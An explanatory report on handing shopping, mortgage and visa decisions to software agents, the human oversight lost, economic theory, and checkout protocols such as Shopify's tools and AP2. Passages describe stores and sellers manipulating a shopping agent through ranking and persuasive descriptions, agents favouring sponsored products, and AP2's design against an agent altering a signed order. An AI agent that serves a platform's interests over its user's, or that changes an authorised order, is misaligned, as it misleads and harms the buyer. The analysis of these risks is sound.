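# Delegating purchases, credit applications and visa processing to software agents: which decisions are handed over and what oversight is lost

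## What is handed over when software buys, applies or decides

A software agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal someone has set, such as placing an order or checking a file. People and institutions now use agents to compare and buy products, prepare and assess loan applications, and sort visa applications, work that shoppers, loan officers and consular staff used to do themselves. Most new agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. The model alone only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it search the web, fill in a form or send a payment. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an early consumer example, OpenAI's Operator, which was released in January 2025 and could order groceries and book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling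 in a web browser much as a person would.

The principal is the person or institution on whose behalf an agent acts. The word comes from the law of agency, in which two people agree that one will act for the other, under the other's control. A standard American summary of that law, which Kolt quotes, treats computer programs for the present as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a software agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The principal also may not instruct the agent directly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the first request, and allows that this may be another program. A shopping agent can pass part of its job to a second agent, which then receives its instructions from the first agent rather than from the person who wanted a television.

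Software agents can act for either side of a transaction. A personal agent acts for the buyer, borrower or visa applicant, and an institutional agent acts for the shop, lender or government. A shopper chooses to use a personal agent and can go back to making the decisions, whereas a borrower has no such choice when a bank's employees hand over their work to automated underwriting (software assessment of whether, and on what terms, to grant a loan). One transaction can involve both kinds of agent. IBM's *What is agentic commerce?* describes a personal agent that searches several retailers for a tent and may then negotiate with other software for a bundled item or a loyalty discount. IBM sells tools for building such agents, so its account is better evidence of what designers intend than of what shoppers do.

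### Five steps in a decision

Buying a television, borrowing for a house and getting permission to visit a country all involve the same five steps: gathering information, shortlisting or sorting, choosing, committing, and review or appeal. The decision takes effect at the committing step, when money leaves an account or an officer refuses a visa. The first four steps are adapted from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who divided automation in general into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it, and proposed that designers decide how far to automate each function. This report adds review as a separate step because it is where the person affected by the decision can object.

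The visa column below follows United States practice, as a lawyers' article on the legal news site Mondaq describes it.

| Step | Buying a television | Applying for a mortgage | Applying for a US visitor visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shopper or personal agent reads specifications, prices, reviews and delivery dates | Borrower supplies income records; lender adds a credit report and an appraisal of the house | Applicant fills in a form; consulate may add earlier applications, travel history and database checks |
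| Shortlisting or sorting | Shopper or agent cuts hundreds of sets to a handful | Software passes the file or sends it to a human underwriter | Tools may flag a mismatch or route the file to extra screening |
| Choosing | Shopper or agent picks a set and a seller | Lender settles whether to lend and on what terms; borrower picks among offers | Officer judges whether the applicant qualifies |
| Committing | Shopper or agent pays | Borrower signs and lender pays out the loan | Officer issues or refuses the visa |
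| Review or appeal | Shopper returns the set or disputes the charge | Lender states its reason for a refusal; borrower can dispute an error | Applicant may send more documents after a temporary refusal |

Software can take over any one of these cells without taking over the adjacent ones, so whether "AI decides" a loan or a visa depends on which step is meant.

### How sorting can settle the outcome

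Suppose a software agent looks through 200 televisions and shows the buyer three. The buyer compares them, picks one and pays, but the agent has already ruled out the other 197, for reasons the buyer may not know.

Lenders built this kind of arrangement long before language models. Countrywide, an American mortgage company, began using a system called CLUES in February 1993. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) describes how CLUES used selected facts from the application, the credit report and the appraisal either to approve the loan, which Countrywide then funded with no further review, or to send the file to a human underwriter. CLUES could not reject anyone. An underwriter could therefore still approve a good borrower whom the software had doubted, but nobody had to review a bad loan that it had approved.

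*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a harder case decided by the European Union's highest court (the CJEU), concerned a woman whom a lender had refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The referring German court doubted this, since the score normally determined whether and how a client would contract with the person. It also saw a gap in protection. If only the lender decides, the scoring company has no duty to explain an automated decision to the borrower, and the lender lacks the details to explain it. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders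 behave. The position would be different for a lender that gives real weight to other factors.

Software may also shape visa officers' decisions, though outsiders can see less of their work. Mondaq reports that there is no public evidence that an AI system approves or refuses American visas by itself; an officer still decides. But tools may compare, flag, summarise or route a file before the officer opens it, and the applicant may never learn what concern they raised. Sorting applications into groups that get different speed or scrutiny is called triage. Triage need not determine the outcome, because an officer who can see why the software flagged a file and has time to disagree still has a decision to make. That may no longer be true if the officer sees only the flag and has a queue waiting.

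### What a human go-between does

Human mediation is the part a person plays between a request and its outcome. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who want a human in an automated process rarely explain what the human is for, and they list nine possible purposes. The functions of human mediation that matter most for shopping, lending and visas overlap heavily with that list.

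A loan officer may notice something that does not fit, such as a payslip from a firm that closed last year. She may make an exception to a guideline that asks for two years in the same job, because a teacher who moved schools in the spring is no worse a risk. She may ask a question the form omits and learn that a gap in someone's earnings was a year spent caring for a parent. In WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem*, Brian Grzebin, who heads mortgage banking at Univest Bank, doubts that AI will ever ask the "poignant questions" that bring out what a buyer needs. He is not a neutral judge, because his business offers borrowers that service.

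The same loan officer can give reasons for a refusal and hear an objection to it. In Crootof and colleagues' terms, she, or the bank through her, can also bear liability or censure for the result. She slows the process too, as does a shopper who waits a night before spending $900. Shopping often involves no broker or clerk, so software that makes a purchase replaces the buyer and removes the time in which the buyer might have reconsidered.

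Some of the purposes on the nine-item list do little for the applicant. A person may be involved to preserve a job or to show that somebody did something.

Removing a human go-between can be an improvement. Loan officers misread files, take dislikes to applicants and discriminate, and brokers charge fees. Crootof and colleagues warn that combining people with software can give the worst of both, because people can slow the software down and their biases can make its decisions less consistent. WTOP reports that approval by a human underwriter can take up to 45 days, and cites 2023 figures from the mortgage company Freddie Mac in which labour makes up about two-thirds of the roughly $11,600 a lender spends to originate a loan. In *Desktop Underwriter* (1997), a paper on the underwriting software built by Fannie Mae, another large American mortgage company, McDonald, Pepe and colleagues counted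 the removal of "subjective reasoning" as a gain because it reduced discrimination. They were describing Fannie Mae's own product, and rules can discriminate too, but the claim is reasonable to test. A change may also improve one function and destroy another, as when every borrower gets the same treatment but has no one to complain to.

### Approval, supervision and later review

Human review is a person's check of a machine's output before or after it takes effect. Its forms differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval before each act, an agent that has found a television for $640 waits and does not order it. Under supervision with a power to stop, the agent gives notice that it will order in ten minutes, then does so unless the person stops it. Under review afterwards, the television has already been delivered when the principal finds the charge on a monthly statement.

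Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval requirement a gate and a veto window a switch. Older scales of automation put the two at adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind, because only a gate requires a person to act before a decision can take effect. They say periodic checks of finished decisions change only how the system treats later cases. An appeal or a return does more for the individual because it reopens the original decision.

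A principal can also set limits before the agent starts. These can be recorded in a mandate, an instruction that states what the agent may buy or do, such as buy one television for under $700 by Friday. Baum and Laux count advance limits as a form of control so long as someone can observe how the system behaves and revise the limits. Such limits restrict the range of decisions the agent can make but don't check each decision, so a $700 cap would block an $800 television but not a bad one at $690.

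*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. It considers approval of every action inherently impossible for an agent that plans and acts through a long task. Supervision then needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and later review needs a record of what the agent did. Although a person can't approve each of the hundred web pages a shopping agent may open, they can approve the single payment at the end, and designers have mostly chosen to put approval there. IBM describes tiers in which agents complete low-risk purchases alone and may need approval for expensive ones. On the five-level scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an agent that does most of the work but leaves critical decisions to its principal is at level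 three. One that handles everything in certain circumstances, with the principal's oversight outside them, is at level four. A tiered shopping agent can be at either level, depending on the price of the purchase.

A required approval step provides oversight only if the person approving forms a judgment. Baum and Laux give the case of a person who must click "approve" before any decision goes ahead but never judges the decisions, and so oversees nothing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead to this. Personal agents add another difficulty because they ask their users for permission as they work, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes blurs the line between user and overseer. These requests take up the attention that a shopper delegated the purchase to save.

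### Fixed rules and loose instructions

Automated underwriting has long been ordinary practice in American mortgage lending. In the early 1990s, loan officers and underwriters still judged most mortgage applications by hand, against written guidelines (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, then introduced automated systems. Lenders used these systems for around two-thirds of American mortgage originations in 2023.

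The early systems got their rules in different ways. Countrywide's developers wrote theirs by observing expert underwriters, while the first versions of Fannie Mae's software largely automated the company's manual guidelines. Freddie Mac drew its rules from statistics on how past loans had performed. Its system rated most conventional applications either "accept" or "caution", and those rated "caution" could still be underwritten manually. In all three systems, people had fixed in advance which facts went in and which answers could come out. Lenders relied on Freddie Mac's proprietary algorithm without seeing how it worked. Fannie Mae added machine-learning models to its system in January 2026 to assess applicants' risk better, according to WTOP. That changes how the software estimates risk, but it still makes a predefined assessment of a standard kind of file.

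A language-model agent may start from a request such as "find me a good television for a bright room, nothing too expensive". The principal has not said what "good" and "too expensive" mean, and somebody has to decide. As Kolt describes it, the model usually breaks the task into smaller ones, stores information externally, and calls on other programs to search, fetch data or pay. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) grades such systems by what people still control. Near the bottom of the scale, the model picks between two paths that a programmer has written. In a multi-step agent, people determine which functions exist, such as search, compare and pay, and the system determines which to use, when and how. At the top of the scale, the system writes and runs new code.

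An institution that automates fixed rules hands over the application of those rules, while a principal who gives an agent a loose instruction also hands over much of the rule-making. The agent's work is also harder to check. An auditor can put the same file through a fixed-rule system twice and expect the same answer, but a language-model agent asked to buy a television may take different steps on a second run and choose a different one. However, an agent that reads ordinary language can consider a letter explaining a gap in earnings or ask a follow-up question, which a two-answer underwriting system cannot do.

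### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can predict what happens when buyers and sellers deal through agents, but its conclusions hold only where its assumptions do. Company records and surveys cover real purchases and real users, but companies choose which figures to publish. In controlled tests of shopping agents, researchers change one thing in a shop, such as a price or the order of the listings, and watch whether the agent's choice changes. This shows what caused the change, but not how often the same thing happens in ordinary shopping. Bargaining experiments have a related weakness, since researchers know exactly what each side stood to gain only because they invented the stakes.

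Lending data show which borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A paired-application test submits applications identical except for one trait, such as a name that signals race, and compares the outcomes. This isolates the trait's effect on the model tested, which may not be the model a lender uses. Government and court records are often the only source of information about visa systems, and agencies keep some important details confidential. Experiments on human reviewers measure how people treat a machine's advice, usually with much less at stake than in a real loan or visa decision. Statutes, judgments and contracts establish who is legally responsible for a decision and who can demand human review, but not how often anyone gets it.

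## What economic theory predicts when agents deal for people

A buyer who hires an estate agent can't list everything that matters in a house and can't watch the agent at work. The agent may misread the instructions, or push a house that earns a higher commission. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and it remains when the agent is a program. The company that supplies the program can still gain from commissions, and the buyer sees no more of the program's work than of a human agent's. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives the example of a user who saves hours and likes the price, but can't tell whether a better offer existed or whether the agent had a reason to favour sponsored products.

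Even a loyal agent needs accurate information about what its principal wants. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, note that people may be unable to state their preferences fully or consistently, and that an agent can misinterpret what they do state. A person selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbours and the resale value, and small errors in describing these preferences can add up to a bad choice. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect the number of things a person cares about to be a good predictor of where people use agents.

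### When delegating is worth it

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Delegate if:

time saved + better choices > expected loss from wrong choices + cost of checking

Each term is in dollars. The expected loss is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by its cost, and it should include only mistakes that the principal would have avoided. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild complains that researchers often compare agents with a nearly all-knowing ideal instead of with the people they would replace.

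The numbers below are invented. The principal's time is worth $30 an hour. The wrong mortgage is a 30-year, $300,000 loan at 6.5% when one at 6% was available, which adds about $11,700 in payments over ten years.

| | $10 refill of dishwasher tablets | Mortgage, brief check | Mortgage, thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 6 minutes: $3.00 | 20 hours: $600 | 20 hours: $600 |
| Better choice | $0.50 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
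| Expected loss | 5% of $10: $0.50 | 20% of $11,700: $2,340 | 5% of $11,700: $585 |
| Checking | 1 minute: $0.50 | 5 hours: $150 | 15 hours: $450 |
| Net result | $2.50 gain | $390 loss | $1,065 gain |

The agent could get almost one refill in three wrong and still be worth using. The mortgage is worth delegating only with a thorough check, which takes 15 of the 20 hours saved. Without the $1,500 gained from the better loan the agent finds, the borrower would do better to shop alone.

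Applying the rule requires an error rate, which the principal often doesn't know. Someone who reorders tablets every month soon notices if the wrong ones arrive, but someone who borrows once a decade may never learn that a cheaper loan was on offer. Rothschild distinguishes agents that assist from agents that transact, because mistakes do more harm once an agent can negotiate and commit. A borrower can let an agent gather loan offers but keep the decision to sign. This prevents the agent from committing the borrower to a bad loan, although it can still miss a good offer.

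Shahidi and colleagues nevertheless expect people to adopt agents first in high-stakes markets such as property and job search, because people there already pay someone to act for them. If an agent replaced a broker who charged $3,000, the briefly checked mortgage would go from a $390 loss to a $2,610 gain, provided the broker would not have caught the mistake. Rothschild thinks people may later use agents more for tiny, frequent purchases, such as content priced at less than a cent, which no person would bother to approve one by one.

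Saving time isn't always a benefit, because some people enjoy running errands. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in workshop slides for the same chapter by citing Kurt Vonnegut's essay on going out to buy envelopes.

### The case for cheaper search and bargaining

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that using a market has costs. Buyers have to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. A firm can avoid some of these costs by giving the work to an employee. Much of the expense is people's time, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do the same work at very little cost. If the researchers are right, firms will buy more of what they now do themselves, and people will attempt transactions that were not worth the effort before.

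A buyer could gain by having an agent choose a phone contract. Many customers choose a plan that doesn't fit how they use their phones, and phone companies profit from the mismatch. An agent that knew a customer's usage could pick a better plan, and companies would earn less from confusing people. An agent could also compare more sellers than anyone has time to visit. As orders moved toward better products, manufacturers would have more reason to improve their products and less reason to advertise them.

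In standard bargaining models, people settle because they are impatient. Software agents could change bargaining because they are limited by computing power instead. An agent could start negotiating with many landlords at once in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. The landlords may have agents too, and a stronger agent could take most of the gain from the deal. Researchers have tested this possibility in bargaining experiments.

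Agents might also make some unusual markets practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method needs everyone to rank their options, and few people will rank thousands of jobs. An agent could produce the ranking from a written description of what someone wants. It could also ask every employer about maternity leave under rules that both sides accept in advance, so that the question wouldn't count against the applicant.

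These predictions are about agents that are more capable and more faithful to their users than today's. The chapter sets aside the engineering problems. One of its five authors, Andrey Fradkin, was working for Amazon when it was published. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on people's welfare as an empirical question, partly because easier transactions create new problems.

### Congestion and confusing prices

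Suppose 100 people each send five job applications, and agents then let each of them send 50. Employers now have 5,000 applications to read for the same jobs, instead of 500. Each applicant is acting sensibly, since sending fewer while everyone else applies widely would only hurt their own chances. But a tailored cover letter is no longer much evidence of interest in the job, and employers may find it harder to pick the right person. The delegation rule leaves out these effects because it counts only the principal's own costs.

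One remedy for congestion is to charge for access. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites might make people pay to post, and they describe a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for reading their pages. Visa offices could face similar congestion if agents made applying effortless, although visa fees already discourage people from applying on a whim.

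Lower search costs may not bring lower prices. The internet largely failed to make sellers charge nearly the same price for the same thing, although many economists had expected it to. Sellers can make products harder to compare, for example by selling a cheap printer that needs expensive ink. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to respond to capable agents with more sophisticated tactics of this kind. An agent may also reveal too much. If it tells a seller exactly what the buyer wants, the seller can offer a closer match but can also work out how much the buyer would pay. The total gain from trade could then grow while the buyer's share shrinks.

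### Who supplies the agent

Shahidi and colleagues use "bowling-shoe" for an agent that a platform provides for use on that platform, such as a retailer's own shopping assistant. The name refers to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers, which fit well enough but stay at the alley. They contrast it with a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries the user's instructions and data from one site to another.

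A platform's agent takes no effort to set up and can use data that outsiders can't see, so it may choose better than an outside agent within that store. But the platform can program it to favour products that earn the platform more, and it may not search other stores. Similarly, a lender's assistant might describe the lender's five mortgages accurately but leave out a cheaper one from another bank. A store's agent may therefore make fewer mistakes than an outside one, but a larger share of them is likely to profit the store.

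Bringing an agent from outside solves only part of the problem, because most people will use one from an AI company rather than build their own. That company also needs revenue, so its agent will serve the user only to the extent that doing so makes the company money. Shahidi and colleagues think competition could push the price of agents toward zero, with advertising paying for them as it does for search engines. In LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, warns that AI platforms can take money for product placement without having to tell the shopper.

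Rothschild expects the market to move toward agents that consumers control and that talk directly to businesses' own agents. He thinks today's outside agents, which click through pages designed for people, will not last because they are too unreliable and unwelcome. But he warns that platforms can protect their market power by refusing to communicate with outside agents. Some retailers already block outside agents.

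### How stores and sellers can exploit the same agent

A loyal agent can still have predictable weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same agent for a desk lamp, and a store lists two. Lamp A is better made and earns its manufacturer $8 a sale, while Lamp B earns $10. The agent buys whichever lamp comes first 70% of the time. With these invented numbers, the store and the manufacturer of Lamp B can each profit without agreeing on anything:

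1. Moving from second place to first raises a lamp's sales from 300 to 700. The extra 400 sales are worth $3,200 to the manufacturer of Lamp A and $4,000 to the manufacturer of Lamp B, who can therefore pay more for first place.
2. The store tries ranking lamps by payment. Its revenue rises, so it keeps the new ranking.
3. The manufacturer of Lamp B tries several product descriptions and keeps the one that sells best. If the agent gives more weight to text near the top of a page, a persuasive description works better in first place.
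4. First place is now worth even more to that manufacturer, so the store can charge more for it. Most of the 1,000 buyers get the worse lamp.

Neither company needs to know why this works. People also favour the first item on a list, but a description that persuades one shopper may put off another. When all shoppers use the same agent, a description that works on the agent works for all of them. The agent can be exploited even if its choices vary, because the description only has to work on average.

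Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, uses the term "vertical tacit collusion" for a store and its suppliers each exploiting a shopper's agent. It is vertical because the store and the manufacturer sit at different levels of the supply chain, and tacit because they make no agreement. Competing sellers who try to keep prices high are constantly tempted to undercut each other, but a store and its suppliers have no such temptation, since each gains from exploiting the agent whatever the other does.

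Affonso simulated a market with one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and sellers learned by trial and error, mostly repeating whatever had earned them the most. The agent scored each product as 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price, plus bonuses for position, badges, persuasive descriptions and decoys (unattractive options that make another product look better). Affonso set the position bonus using tests in which real shopping agents favoured products near the top of the page. First place adds 1.30 to a product's score, while quality and price together separate the best product from the worst by only about 0.05.

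Affonso measured buyers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When the platform and sellers both learned, buyers' gain fell by 37.1% compared with a market that ranked products by quality and had no manipulation. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because the platform still ranked by quality and the better sellers could invest more in their descriptions. Adding the separate effects would give a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both learned.

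The platform's ranking mattered most. Sellers' tactics helped buyers slightly when quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, but did great harm when the platform ranked by payment alone. A store that mixes payment with quality would fall in the harmless range, so the result is less alarming for ordinary sponsored listings than the headline figure suggests.

These results depend on several assumptions. The agent never becomes less biased, and when Affonso replaced it with an unbiased one, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Prices follow a fixed formula, so a good seller can't win customers back with a discount. The platform earns money only from sellers' bids, and buyers never leave after a bad purchase. A store that takes a commission on sales or relies on repeat customers would have more reason to rank by quality.

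The published payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. A winning bid costs a seller at least 0.30, but the three lowest-quality sellers make about 0.30 or less on a sale, so they would roughly break even or lose money by bidding. When only the platform learns, sellers never bid, so the platform earns no revenue under any ranking and has nothing to learn from. The 27.0% figure is therefore doubtful, and so is the estimate of extra harm that depends on it. The lamp example shows that the mechanism is possible, but the simulation is weak evidence of how large its effect would be.

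Affonso also tested a form of human review in which consumers independently overrode half of the agent's recommendations. This reduced the harm substantially, but buyers still lost 15.1% and had to redo half of the choosing themselves.

### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when institutions need people less. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them on purpose, by voting or by boycotting a company. Second, institutions depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Even a shop that exploits its customers needs their money. They think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

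If software does the work more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. Companies that insist on human staff lose business to competitors that use software, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. The companies that profit can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would help people buy things, but it would also make them depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power. At the extreme, people can't influence what happens to them or even secure basic necessities.

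Kulveit and colleagues observe that officials apply rules through their own judgment and that soldiers can refuse orders. Loan officers and visa officers have similar discretion on a smaller scale. Replacing them with a program gives managers more consistent control, but it also removes people who might have refused an instruction.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a reply on an economics blog, questions whether humans were ever in control and finds no real argument that AI systems would collude against them. The collusion objection does not refute the argument it responds to, which requires only that separate companies and governments follow their own incentives. The reply's point about ownership is stronger. If anyone can copy a capable model cheaply, many people may own useful AI and keep some bargaining power.

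*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own capital and could tax AI systems' earnings. It also questions why the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. It therefore considers extreme concentration of power far more likely than the disempowerment of everyone, provided AI systems do what people want. For a borrower with no capital, though, the two outcomes may differ little, because the bank no longer needs her whether a few owners control it or nobody does.

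The same reply argues that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be an improvement, and that society could fix problems as they appear. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that society could, because the process may weaken the institutions needed to fix them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they underestimate resistance. He objects that every feedback in their scenario makes the problem worse and that people have little room to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. A bank that dismissed its loan officers might face protests, new laws or a competitor that advertised human staff. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they don't estimate how strong it would be relative to the pressure to automate.

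The least supported step in the argument is that institutions will treat people worse if they need them less. Oil states provide some evidence for this, but they differ from other countries in many ways besides how they raise money. The step also looks stronger for some institutions than for others. Shops need buyers, and lenders need borrowers who repay, even if neither employs anyone. Most visa applicants don't vote or pay income tax in the country they want to visit, so its government never depended on them much. They may have little in their favour besides a sympathetic officer, though an indifferent or prejudiced officer may also be their main obstacle.

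*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts deference to a model as disempowerment only if it distorts someone's view of reality or leads to judgments and actions at odds with their own values. By that standard, a shopper who lets an agent choose which tablets to buy has given up very little. The number of decisions people delegate is therefore not enough to show whether they have been disempowered.

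### What each theory predicts

The table lists four testable predictions from the three theories. The last row applies Kulveit and colleagues' argument to individual institutions because no one can run a trial on a whole civilisation.

| Prediction about | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper transactions (Shahidi and colleagues) | Buyers with agents compare more sellers and pay less for the same quality | Total prices stay level or rise because sellers make offers harder to compare |
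| Agent ownership (Shahidi and colleagues) | Given the same request, a store's agent picks products that profit the store more often than an outside agent does | Both kinds of agent choose alike |
| Vertical tacit collusion (Affonso) | Buyers do much worse when a store ranks by payment alone, and agents without position bias escape most of the harm | Unbiased agents do just as badly, or sellers' tactics harm buyers even under quality ranking |
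| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Banks and agencies that replace more staff grant fewer justified exceptions and correct fewer errors in later years | People get equal or better treatment after the staff leave |

Shops can test the first three predictions by changing a price, a ranking or an agent and recording what the agent buys. Testing the fourth requires years of records from institutions that automated at different times. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much it spends unsupervised. Those figures would measure how far software has replaced people, but a test also requires records of how each institution treated the people who depended on it.

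## Purchases in practice: products, transaction shares and surveys

A software agent can now search for a product, put it in a cart and place the order at many online stores. The buyer usually approves the payment, although some services let the buyer set a budget in advance instead. Agents still complete well under 1% of online purchases. Far more people ask an AI system what to buy and then place the order themselves.

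### From request to order

Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other businesses, tells developers how their agents can buy from those stores. Suppose a buyer asks an agent for a television under $700 by Friday. In the process that Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* recommends, the agent runs on its developer's server:

1. The agent identifies itself and searches Shopify's catalogue.
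2. It puts a television in a cart and can show the buyer an estimated total.
3. It turns the cart into a checkout, which has final prices, and fills in details such as the delivery address.
4. It sends the buyer a link to the store's payment page, where the buyer reviews the order and pays.

For some checkouts, the agent can also place the order itself, but it may not be clear in advance which ones qualify. In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, a developer describes submitting an order that included the items, buyer and totals. Shopify's system rejected it as ineligible and sent back a link for the buyer to finish the purchase.

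Since 28 September 2026, an agent that works inside the buyer's own web browser can place orders too. Before then, it could fill a cart but had to leave the checkout to the buyer. It now has three main tools:

- `get_checkout` reads the order on the page that the buyer has open.
- `update_checkout` changes the address, delivery option, discount code or payment method.
- `complete_checkout` places the order.

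According to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, the agent can't change the items at checkout or enter a new card. It can pick a card the buyer has saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. Before placing the order, it must show the buyer the items and total and "get their permission to place it". An earlier approval to use Shop Pay does not count as permission. If Shop Pay requires a login or the buyer's bank runs a security check, the buyer has to take over.

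A bank's security check holds up the purchase until the buyer responds. The permission rule is an instruction to agent developers, so it seems to protect the buyer only if the agent follows it.

Shopify is less strict with personal agents that connect to Shop, its app for shoppers. According to Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents*, the agent normally prepares an order and leaves the buyer to pay. But the buyer can turn on "Pay without approval" and set a weekly, monthly or total budget. The agent never sees the card number, and the buyer can withdraw permission at any time.

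The buyer is responsible for whatever the agent orders, and Shopify warns that disputing a purchase might not work. The agent also accepts each store's returns policy on the buyer's behalf, so Shopify suggests telling it to avoid stores that don't take returns. The budget, like any limit set in advance, restricts how much the buyer can lose but doesn't check what the agent chooses to buy.

This is a large change for Shopify. According to eMarketer, its earlier rules banned "buy-for-me" agents and any other process that could complete a purchase without a person's approval.

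### How a signed mandate works

When a program places an order, the store and the company handling the payment need to know that a person authorised it. In September 2025, Google announced AP2, a protocol for proving this. More than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

AP2 uses mandates, which the buyer signs digitally. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the store that the agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the buyer is present, the purchase works like this:

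1. The store sends the agent a signed copy of the exact order, including the television and its price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on conventional code instead of a language model. The screen shows the buyer the order, and the buyer signs.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the buyer's payment details. That company checks it and returns a payment credential, such as a token that stands in for the card number.
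4. The agent gives the store the credential and the checkout mandate. The store confirms that the order matches the one it issued and takes the payment.
5. The store and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the store's order, a short code computed from its contents. If the agent switched the television after the buyer signed, the code would no longer match. AP2 needs this protection because it treats a language-model agent as a potential attacker.

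If the buyer won't be present, they sign a set of limits instead, such as one television for under $700 by Friday. The signed limits include the agent's cryptographic key, so another program can't use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. Once the agent finds a television, it signs the order itself, and the store and payment companies check the order against the limits. The agent must not reuse the limits unless the first order was rejected.

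The limits may be incomplete. The agent writes them from the buyer's request, and AP2 lets developers decide how it does this. If the buyer wanted a television for a bright room and the agent left out the bright room, the buyer would have to notice before signing.

The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence if the buyer later disputes the purchase. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep them or how to resolve the dispute.

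The table shows who acts at each point in the four arrangements.

| Step | Shopify's browser tools | Shop with "Pay without approval" | AP2, buyer present | AP2, buyer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the request | Buyer | Buyer, who also sets a budget | Buyer | Buyer, who also signs limits |
| Searching and filling the cart | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Approving the exact order | Buyer | Nobody | Buyer | Agent, within the limits |
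| Placing the order | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Returning or disputing it | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |

### Agents that shoppers can use

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT, began in September 2025 with sellers on Etsy. *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the process often made errors and that few merchants adopted it. Merchants considered OpenAI's fee of 4% of each sale too expensive. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* also mentions reportedly disappointing sales at Walmart.

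OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026. Shoppers could still find products from Shopify stores in ChatGPT, but they now paid on the store's own website (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Shopify sends product information to AI services automatically, so a merchant doesn't have to build its own ChatGPT app to appear there, according to Digiday. ChatGPT therefore still gathered information and shortlisted products, but buyers again completed the purchase themselves.

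In June 2026, Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT so that the chatbot could buy from potentially any merchant that takes Visa. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150, which ChatGPT then finds and buys. Visa said the service would have spending limits, approval steps and a list of approved merchants. Neither Visa nor OpenAI said what it would cost customers or merchants.

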